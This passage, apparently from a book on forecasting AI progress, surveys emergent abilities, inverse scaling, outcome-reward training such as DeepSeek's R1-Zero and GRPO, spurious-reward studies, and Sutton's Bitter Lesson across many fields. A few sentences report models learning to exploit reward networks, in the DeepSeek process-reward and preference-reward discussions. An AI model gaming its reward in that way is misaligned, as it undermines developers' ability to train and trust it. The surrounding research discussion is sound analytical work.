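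In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only when all of them are right. If errors are independent, the chance of a right answer is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power, the same calculation that LeCun applied to long answers:

| Accuracy per token | Average tokens right out of 10 | Whole answers right |
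|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |

The weakest of these models gets half of the tokens right, but it would most likely score zero on a test with 100 questions. The second improvement in accuracy per token is half the size of the first, but it adds more than four times as much to the final score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that smoother measures, such as the probability of each token, can follow a predictable power law where exact-match scores jump.

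Exact-match scoring explains part of GPT-3's jump in arithmetic. If we treat a three-digit sum as three independent digits, the largest model's 80% accuracy on whole answers corresponds to about 93% per digit, and the second-largest model's accuracy of less than 10% corresponds to less than 46% per digit. Per-digit accuracy therefore at least doubled between the two models, while the exact-match score rose more than eightfold.

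*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) covers some of the replies. Du and colleagues found that certain abilities appear only once pretraining loss falls below a threshold, and that the threshold remains under smoother measures. Lu and colleagues concluded that the supposedly emergent abilities come from in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language combined. If so, there are fewer separate surprises, but in-context learning itself still needs explaining. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability that improves steadily under a finer measure should still count as emergent.

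For forecasting, the label "emergent" matters less than whether someone measured the right quantity in time. Schaeffer's argument implies that a forecaster who tracked per-token accuracy could have seen progress that didn't appear in exact-match scores. But the forecast would still have to be precise, because someone who predicted a per-token accuracy of 0.90 instead of 0.95 would expect 35% of ten-token answers to be right instead of 60%. Users also need the whole answer to be correct, since one wrong digit makes a sum wrong.

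Some surprises remain under any scoring rule. Induction heads caused a sudden change in the loss, which is already a smooth measure, although this happened during each model's training rather than between model sizes. Asking a model for intermediate steps improved its results without any change to the model or the scoring rule. Researchers also can't use a smooth measure to foresee an ability that nobody has thought to test.

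### Tasks that got worse and then recovered

Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, offered money for tasks where this happens, and *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) reports evidence of it on 11 datasets. In one of them, the model has to say whether a bet was a good decision. In all the examples in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose, but in the final question a good bet loses or a bad one wins. Larger models were more likely to judge the bet by its result. Other tasks could lead models to repeat a famous phrase instead of following an instruction, imitate undesirable patterns in their training text, or answer an easier question than the one asked.

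Many of these trends later reversed. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), performance rose again in even larger models on six of the eleven tasks. With one worked demonstration in the prompt, every task's scaling curve became U-shaped or flat. A forecast of either steady improvement or continued decline would have been wrong for most of these tasks.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models still do worse than smaller ones on between 3.9% and 11.3% of the problems in several benchmarks. The paper calls the effect very large, but its estimate uses only the problems that showed the effect, which exaggerates the size. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents specially built tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer.

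### Forecasting abilities before they appear

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes an early success in forecasting how often the model would solve groups of short programming problems. The company made the forecasts before training finished, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate, which changes more regularly than the success rate itself. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group, and the company had left out the 15 hardest problems.

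This method needs small models that succeed at least occasionally. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied the harder case in which small models do no better than chance. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. The team fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data, measured how far this moved the point at which the ability appeared, and fitted a curve to estimate where it would appear without fine-tuning. In some cases, they could accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability.

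GPT-3's largest model used about 13 times as much computing power as the second largest, so a forecast that reaches only fourfold ahead would not have covered the gap between them. Snell and colleagues also tested the method on four benchmarks where large models had already succeeded.

Another approach might be to forecast when a model's loss will reach a tipping point like those Du and colleagues found, since developers can forecast loss much further ahead. But they would first need to know the tipping point for that ability, and so far researchers have found tipping points by looking at models that already have the ability.

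## Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer

Chain-of-thought prompting made language models reason better without extra training. The natural next step was to train them to reason, so researchers had to decide what to reward. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. A process reward scores every step, so it can show where a solution went wrong. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) explains that process rewards can also catch mistakes in solutions that happen to reach the right answer.

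In 2023 the published evidence favoured process rewards, which score each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues trained networks to judge solutions to competition mathematics problems, some with labels for each step and others with one label for the whole solution. Each network then picked the solution it rated highest from 500 attempts at each problem. The networks trained on step labels picked correct solutions more often at every amount of training data. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) reported later that year that research generally favoured step labels. The main drawback of step labels was their cost, because skilled people had to write them.

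But Lightman's networks only chose among finished solutions and did not guide reinforcement learning. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had compared feedback on final answers with feedback on steps in school mathematics. They found that both led to similar error rates in the final answers, but feedback on steps led to sounder reasoning.

Outcome rewards also seemed too sparse. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information about an answer that may run to thousands of tokens, and a model that never solves a problem learns nothing from it. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addressed this by starting the model near the end of a correct solution, where it could reach the answer more easily. Other researchers tried explicit search, in which a program explores many partial solutions and a second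 network scores them to determine which to continue.

There were some signs that simpler training could work. In STaR, a method Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, a model wrote out its reasoning and was then fine-tuned on the reasoning that had led to right answers. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought. Its score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) would have placed it among the top 500 students in the United States. OpenAI disclosed little about the method, as *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* notes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether o1 had needed rewards for individual steps or search.

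### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. Its team started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, and trained it into R1-Zero without showing it any worked solutions.

At each training step the model answered 32 questions 16 times each. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code on test cases, and gave a reward of 1 or 0. A second reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between two markers, but nothing scored the reasoning itself. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compared each answer with the others to the same question:

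advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are right, and ignore the reward for format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The rarer a right answer is, the larger its advantage:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
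|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group teaches the model nothing.

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If A is the advantage and ρ is the new probability of the sampled output divided by its old one, training maximises

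min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. Once ρ passes 1 + ε, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up, and once it falls below 1 − ε, a negative advantage no longer pushes it down. This keeps one batch from changing the model too much. A further penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy.

Every step in an answer receives the same advantage, so training on a correct answer also reinforces any unnecessary steps in it. Process rewards, which score individual steps, were meant to fix this. Training with outcome rewards instead relies on useful steps appearing more often in correct answers than in wrong ones across many samples.

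Sparse rewards are a problem when a model almost never answers correctly. If a model solves a question 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 93% chance of containing at least one right answer. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.16%. Outcome rewards therefore need a base model that already succeeds occasionally, and the models of 2024 occasionally solved far harder problems than the models of 2022 did.

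### Longer answers and higher scores

DeepSeek has published two figures for R1-Zero's final accuracy on AIME 2024. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% according to the January preprint, or to 77.9% according to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* published in *Nature* later that year. Both versions give the same scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on two programming tests. They also agree on the AIME score when the model answers each problem many times and only its most common answer counts, which is 86.7%. DeepSeek may simply have rescored the same model. By either figure, accuracy rose by more than 55 percentage points.

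R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek never rewarded length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point in training its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. In a famous example, it stopped halfway through an equation, wrote that this was an "aha moment" and started again. The preprint called such behaviour unexpected. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team toned down descriptions that made the model sound human after peer review.

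DeepSeek's engineers had more influence on the length than this suggests. They capped answers at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 of 10,400. When they doubled the cap, both accuracy and length jumped. Zichen Liu and colleagues argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that GRPO can also favour length because it averages over the tokens in an answer, so a long wrong answer is penalised less per token than a short one. They also found that V3-Base produced "aha" passages before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base's pretraining text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have taught it some of this style.

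The method depended heavily on the base model. When DeepSeek applied similar training to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters for over 10,000 steps, the model scored only 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same model scored 72.6% after distillation, in which DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on solutions produced with the help of larger DeepSeek models. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added readable examples and further rounds of training to build R1, the version for users, which scored 79.8% on AIME 2024.

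### Step rewards and tree search at DeepSeek

DeepSeek had also tried the approaches that many researchers expected to need, including process rewards. The preprint gives three reasons why process rewards were unsuccessful. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to judge whether a step is right, since automatic labels were poor and human labels were too expensive at scale. Finally, when a network supplies the reward, the model being trained learns to exploit that network's mistakes. DeepSeek still found process rewards useful for ranking finished answers, as Lightman and colleagues had, but this benefit did not carry over to large-scale training.

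The team also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which had helped DeepMind's AlphaGo master the board game Go. They split answers into parts and used a value network to decide which parts to extend. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, so they limited how far each branch could grow, and the model sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. The value network was also hard to train, which made it hard for the model to keep improving.

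These accounts are short and give no scores, and DeepSeek warns that its failures don't mean either approach is unworkable. Still, the accounts show that a team that succeeded with outcome rewards had thought the alternatives were worth trying.

Nobody seems to have recorded forecasts for this experiment, so its surprisal is unknown. The direction of the result was not very surprising after STaR and o1. DeepSeek's team skipped human solutions because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The size of the gain from such a simple reward was more surprising, and so was the timing. DeepSeek roughly matched o1's early results and published its method four months after OpenAI announced o1.

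### Whether the training adds new abilities

The gains looked like new reasoning ability, but Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, questioned this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

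On a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 16%. With 128 attempts per problem, where one success is enough, the trained model averages 50% and the base model 96%.

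Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. The team concluded that training had made existing solutions more likely and had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. Distillation widened that range.

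Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so the team read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest school mathematics problems. The base model and the trained model had each solved 25 of these. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. The pattern also appeared in programming, where guessing a right answer is much harder.

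One reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more varied tasks. It solved some problems that the starting model failed at regardless of the number of attempts. Many of the models in Yue's mathematics tests had trained on only two standard problem sets, and Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that larger-scale training might do better.

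*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), another reply, describes a method that finds problems at the edge of what the base model can solve, adds guidance from a teacher, and then applies reinforcement learning. Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models scored higher with both 1 and 256 attempts. But the teacher supplies reasoning from outside, much as distillation does, so this result fits Yue's findings about ordinary outcome rewards.

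How much the dispute matters in practice depends on whether the user can identify the right answer. A student who has 128 different answers to a homework problem and can't tell which is right is hardly better off than with none, so a higher success rate on the first attempt helps. A programmer with reliable tests can run all 128 attempts and keep the one that passes, so the base model's wider range could be more useful.

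### Scores that rose with random rewards

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, the reward might not need to be accurate. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, took this to its limit. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that many researchers used for such experiments, with several rewards that had little or nothing to do with being right. It started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

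| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The direction of this result was surprising because a coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so almost anyone would have predicted no improvement. Other model families behaved more as expected. Spurious rewards improved Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse.

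Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's use of Python code in its answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random rewards, over 95% of answers contained code. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, while the same sentence lowered a Llama model's score by more than 20.

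This still doesn't explain how a coin toss could favour any habit. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so random rewards become a mix of rewards and penalties. Because most of the answers are right, both fall mostly on right answers and should cancel out on average.

Clipping can upset this balance. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example with ε = 0.2. If a token had a probability of 50% when the model wrote it, the limits are 40% and 60%. Above 60%, clipping blocks further increases but not decreases, so random rewards push the probability back down on average. Below 40%, they push it back up. For a token that started at 85%, the upper limit is 102%, which no probability can reach. Clipping can then block decreases but never increases, so the token becomes more likely on average. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model was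 already confident about. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the reliable gain disappeared, although individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

Wu and colleagues argued that the answers Qwen was confident in were mostly memorised. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's completion rate fell to zero on problems published after Qwen2.5, so the model had almost certainly seen much of MATH-500 in pretraining. Its score before training was also misleading, because it did much worse with the standard chat format than with the bare question. Much of the apparent gain only brought it back to the level it could reach without that format.

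The team then generated long arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. With correct rewards, Qwen beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. This counts slightly against Yue's conclusion, although Yue's tests allowed hundreds of attempts. The correct reward also gave partial credit for close answers, because the model almost never got the long decimals exactly right.

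Contamination explains much of the effect, but perhaps not all of it. In Shao's tests, random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, while spurious rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended. This difference fits memorisation, but Qwen also kept its accuracy on familiar problems when the numbers in them changed, which it could not have done from memorised answers alone. Long arithmetic problems are new to the model, but the model is also less sure of each token in them than in competition problems, so the clipping account predicts little gain from random rewards there even without any contamination.

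*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026), by Chen and colleagues, proposes a model of why spurious rewards could help even on uncontaminated tests. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) instead proposes that training with them shifts Qwen towards retrieving stored answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. It finds agreement that tests older than the model can make almost any reward look useful. A forecaster who had expected coin-toss rewards to teach no mathematics may well have been right that the model would learn none, despite being badly wrong about its MATH-500 score.

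### Outcome rewards in 2026

Reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards is now a standard part of building leading models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) credits it with a central role in their recent progress and in the rise of AI agents. It works best where a program can judge the result. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training questions because their correctness was hard to check, though proofs written in a language such as Lean can be checked automatically. For writing and similar tasks, DeepSeek used reward networks trained on preferences, but only briefly, because the model learned to exploit them with longer training.

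Step-by-step judging has also returned in a form that doesn't need anyone to label the steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to mark each step of a solution and then say whether the whole solution is right, but rewards only the final verdict. The model can still learn to judge steps because marking them well helps it reach the right verdict.

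How well outcome rewards work depends on what the model learned beforehand. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applied the same training to checkpoints from different stages of one pretraining run. The later checkpoints improved, but the early ones barely did, even with correct rewards. A researcher who tested the method only on an early checkpoint would have had good evidence that it doesn't work.

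## General learning methods against hand-built knowledge across fields

DeepSeek's decision to train R1-Zero without human solutions fitted an argument that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had made six years earlier. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use growing computing power end up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge of the problem.

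His explanation starts from the falling price of computation. A research project lasts only a few years, so researchers plan as if they will always have the computers they have now. The obvious way to improve a program on a fixed computer is to add what people know about the task, such as how the vocal tract shapes speech. This is satisfying and helps at first, but later it complicates the program and makes extra computing power harder to use. The breakthrough then comes from people who used that power for search (trying many possibilities) or learning.

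Sutton's claim is about which approach wins in the long run. People sometimes take from the essay the much stronger claim that built-in structure never helps, but he grants that added knowledge always helps in the short term. He also notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, in which the network applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. This design, chosen by people, lets a network that has learned to spot an ear in one corner spot it anywhere.

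### Image recognition in 2012

In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, and only one team did in 2012, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). These entries are good evidence of what the field expected, because researchers chose their methods before they knew the result. Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, likewise remembers that most of her colleagues saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact", as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts.

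The only deep learning entry, AlexNet, won with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. An answer counted as wrong if the right category was not among the program's five best guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the 15.3% came from averaging seven networks, two of which had also trained on the rest of the ImageNet collection. Averaging five networks trained without the extra images gave 16.4%, and a single network gave 18.2%.

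The best error in the ImageNet contest had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. At that pace, AlexNet's 16.4% in 2012 came about three years early. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates four or six years using other measures of progress, but notes that two earlier contests make a very short trend. It was probably more surprising that a deep network won than that it won by so much. By 2014 nearly every entry was a deep network, and by 2017 the winning error had fallen to 2.25%, compared with about 5% for a trained person, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

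AlexNet was close in design to a network that Yann LeCun had described in 1998, but it had 60 million parameters instead of 60,000. That fits Sutton's account well, though people had supplied a good deal besides computing power. Krizhevsky and his colleagues wrote that their model needed "lots of prior knowledge" to make up for the data they lacked, and convolution provided some of it. They also trained the network on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph, since these still show the same object. Without the copies, it overfitted badly. Li's team had paid three people to look at each of ImageNet's 14 million images.

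The rival programs also relied partly on learning. The 2011 winner fed hand-designed image features to a classifier that learned from examples, according to the contest organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). AlexNet learned the features as well, starting from raw pixel colours.

### Speech and translation

Vision researchers could have learned from speech recognition, where, by Sutton's account, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and sounds as early as a US government contest in the 1970s. In 2009 Hinton's group trained a neural network on speech using graphics chips, and the quality of the results surprised even him. Two years later, Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft used a deep network to cut the word error rate on recorded telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. Their system still used the older statistical method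 for matching sounds to words, which later systems did not need.

Machine translation went through the same change twice. When IBM researchers proposed in 1988 to translate by statistics instead of grammar rules, an anonymous reviewer objected that "the crude force of computers is not science". Statistical systems were nevertheless dominant by the 2000s, and neural networks later displaced them. Google began switching to neural translation in September 2016, after human raters found that the neural system made about 60% fewer errors on simple, isolated sentences.

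Statistical translation was still the better choice for languages with little written text when neural systems began to overtake it elsewhere. Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles compared the two methods in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), training English-to-Spanish systems on different amounts of text. With about 0.4 million words, the neural system scored 1.6 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, and the statistical system scored 16.4. With 24 million words, the neural system was slightly ahead.

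### Go and chess

The best-known wrong forecast was about Go. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who told the New York Times in 1997 that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at the game. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed it would take another ten years, but added that he didn't like to make predictions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, in March 2016.

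Experts disagreed about how soon Go programs would overtake people. Google Research's *AlphaGo* said experts had predicted at least ten more years. In 2011, however, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in playing strength and predicted that it would take about four years. Michael Bowling, who studies game-playing programs at the University of Alberta, said in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. Nobody seems to have surveyed the field properly, so the ten-year figure describes the view of some experts, not a consensus.

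AlphaGo first learned from games between strong human players, and its search used some hand-made features. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play. After three days of training it beat its predecessor 100–0, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017). This is the strongest single case for Sutton, because the version without human games was much stronger. It is weaker evidence for the importance of computing power, since Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the new version needed less of it, in the Future of Life Institute's *DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero Becomes Go Champion Without Human Assistance* (2017).

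Thompson and colleagues tried to measure how much computing power had contributed to progress in computer Go and chess. Across decades of programs, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 points on the Elo rating scale in Go and 242 in chess. A player rated 242 points above an opponent should take about 80% of the points in a match. Differences in computing power accounted for 49% of the variation in strength in Go and 88% in chess. But algorithms improved over the same years, so a calculation that includes only computing power will attribute some of their effect to it. The paper cites a finding that a modern chess program could have played at Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer. IBM needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second to beat him in 1997.

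Chess engines later developed in a way that Sutton's essay gave no reason to expect. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess and in 2017 beat Stockfish, an engine that judged positions by hand-written rules. In 2020, when large self-taught networks seemed to be the future, Stockfish's developers added a very small network of a type that Yu Nasu had designed for Japanese chess. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so an ordinary processor can update the last result instead of starting again, which leaves time to search millions of positions a second. Stockfish has dominated computer championships since, and its developers deleted the last hand-written judging rules in 2024. Learning had replaced human knowledge of chess, but the network's design still relied on human knowledge of search and processors.

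### Proteins and weather

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and biologists had tried for 50 years to predict the shape from the chain. In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median accuracy score of 92.4 out of 100 in CASP, a contest to predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. A score of around 90 is comparable with laboratory results. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, told *Science* that he had never thought he would see this in his lifetime. People who followed the contest had some warning, because the first AlphaFold had won it in 2018.

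AlphaFold 2 had a lot of biology and geometry built into its design. It compared each protein with its evolutionary relatives, since amino acids that change together often touch. It also passed information around triangles of amino acids, because the distances between any three points have to be consistent. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over decades. AlphaFold 3 dropped much of the built-in geometry in 2024, as Sutton would have predicted, but a team that had built in none of it would probably not have won in 2020.

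Weather forecasting fits his scheme less neatly, because traditional forecasts, which rely on hand-written physics equations, kept improving with more computing power and showed no sign of a plateau. The US weather agency, NOAA, increased its computing power nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. Its average error in predicting temperature three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, and Thompson and colleagues associate each tenfold increase in computing power with a further drop of a third of a degree.

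In 2021, Martin Schultz and colleagues wrote in *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?* that doing so would require several fundamental breakthroughs. Less than two years later, DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading European physics model on about 90% of 1,380 measures, producing a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its own learned model into regular operation in February 2025. NOAA followed in December with several models, including one that combines learned and physics-based forecasts and, according to the agency, outperforms either alone.

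Once trained, learned weather models need far less computation than the physics models they outperform. They trained on decades of past weather as reconstructed by a physics model, rather than on raw measurements, and they usually start each forecast from conditions that a physics model helped to estimate. Meteorologists who thought that learning could never replace the physical equations were wrong about forecasting, but the equations were still used to produce the training data.

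### Olympiad mathematics

Specialised systems that write proofs in a formal language such as Lean seemed to have an advantage in mathematics, because the formal language gives them reliable feedback. In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal standard as a combined system at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first translated the problems into formal language, and one solution took three days. A year later, a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary English within the contest's time limit. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) traces both results to AlphaGo's methods.

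A general model overtook specialised ones within twelve months, which is consistent with Sutton's rule. But the general model was trained on an enormous amount of human mathematics, while AlphaProof's strength came largely from training on formal problems and checking its own attempts. The result is evidence against the rule if the models are compared by how much human knowledge went into them.

### Tables, cars and robots

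Most business and medical data sits in tables, with a row for each customer or patient. For years the best programs for such data were collections of decision trees, each of which asks a series of questions about single columns, such as whether a patient is over 60. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared them with deep networks on 45 datasets, and the trees still performed better after extensive tuning of both. One reason was that columns like age and income each have their own meaning. When the team mixed the columns together mathematically, the trees lost their lead. For more than a decade after AlexNet, an expert who applied Sutton's rule to tables would have wrongly expected deep networks to outperform trees.

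TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2025, changed this for small tables. It is a transformer that takes the whole training table as its prompt and fills in the missing answers by in-context learning. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods did after four hours of tuning. The developers pretrained it on about 130 million artificial tables, using a program they wrote to generate random chains of cause and effect, so their beliefs about what real tables look like went into the data. Trees remained strong on larger tables in *TabArena*, a benchmark from later that year.

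Self-driving cars progressed more slowly than some people expected, whatever the method. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, said in 2015 that he wanted his 11-year-old son never to need a driving licence. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, using laser sensors, detailed maps and separate modules for different parts of the task. Tesla relied much more on learning, and in 2024 replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code with a neural network. When it launched its own taxi service in June 2025, the cars still carried a safety monitor. Waymo, which built more structure into its system, was years ahead, though the comparison is imperfect because Waymo also relies heavily on learning and has more sensors.

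Robotics ran short of data. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021, and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba explained that the company could progress faster where data was plentiful. Sutton's argument depends on computation getting cheaper, but medical tables, texts in rare languages and records of robots handling objects do not get cheaper at the same rate. Go did not have this problem, because a program can generate as many games as its computing power allows.

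### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within about a week. *A Better Lesson* argues that learning systems still rely on human ingenuity, because people design the network, choose the training procedure, and collect and label the data. Brooks also thinks some knowledge would be more efficient to build in. A network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign, an error no person would make, because people know that stop signs are red. Networks lack colour constancy, the ability to recognise a surface's colour under different lighting, and he thought tens of millions of images were too few to teach it.

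Brooks is right about where the effort goes, and nearly every winner described above supports him. AlexNet's builders tackled the lighting problem in the way he describes, by altering the colours of their training images, which lowered the error by more than one percentage point. But Brooks doesn't show that the amount of effort stays the same. Convolution had to be invented only once, and thousands of teams then reused it on X-rays and satellite photographs, whereas hand-made features for recognising faces are little help in recognising tumours. If most of the human design in a learning system carries over to the next task, Sutton's advice is good even though every system contains plenty of it.

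Brooks also complained about cost. He wanted researchers to count electricity and money as well as accuracy, and pointed out that a self-driving car's computers drew about 2,500 watts while a human brain needs 20. He also feared that only very large companies could afford the training, which has largely happened at the frontier. These costs do not count against Sutton's forecast of which methods perform best, but they matter a great deal to a university choosing what to work on.

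### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton does not cite *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to build ever larger language models, though many people do. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Patel asked him whether these models are an example of his lesson. He replied that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of an approach that relies on human knowledge losing to a more general one.

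Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle but had always turned out badly in practice. AlphaGo Zero supports Sutton's view, while the success of training pretrained language models with outcome rewards mostly supports Patel's.

This exchange shows that the rule is hard to disprove. It can explain language models' continued success by their use of computation, or their replacement by their dependence on human text. Sutton also set no deadline for "the long run", so wherever hand-built methods still lead, that lead can always be called temporary.

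### What the rule would have predicted

Sutton chose his examples knowing how they had ended, and there is little evidence that doesn't depend on his choice. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of 20 years of papers from a major computer vision conference, which found strong adherence to the lesson's principles. This shows which methods researchers adopted, but researchers may follow fashion as well as results. A more direct test of reinforcement learning methods, also cited there, found that general techniques for stabilising training beat specialised ones across a variety of environments.

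Suppose an expert who shared Sutton's view had given an 80% chance, in each field, that general learning methods would overtake hand-built ones within ten years, while a sceptic had given 20%. The expert's total surprise, measured in bits, would be lower than the sceptic's if this happened in more than half the fields. It did happen in most of the famous cases, but those are not a fair sample, and nobody has a list of all the fields where someone could have made such a forecast.

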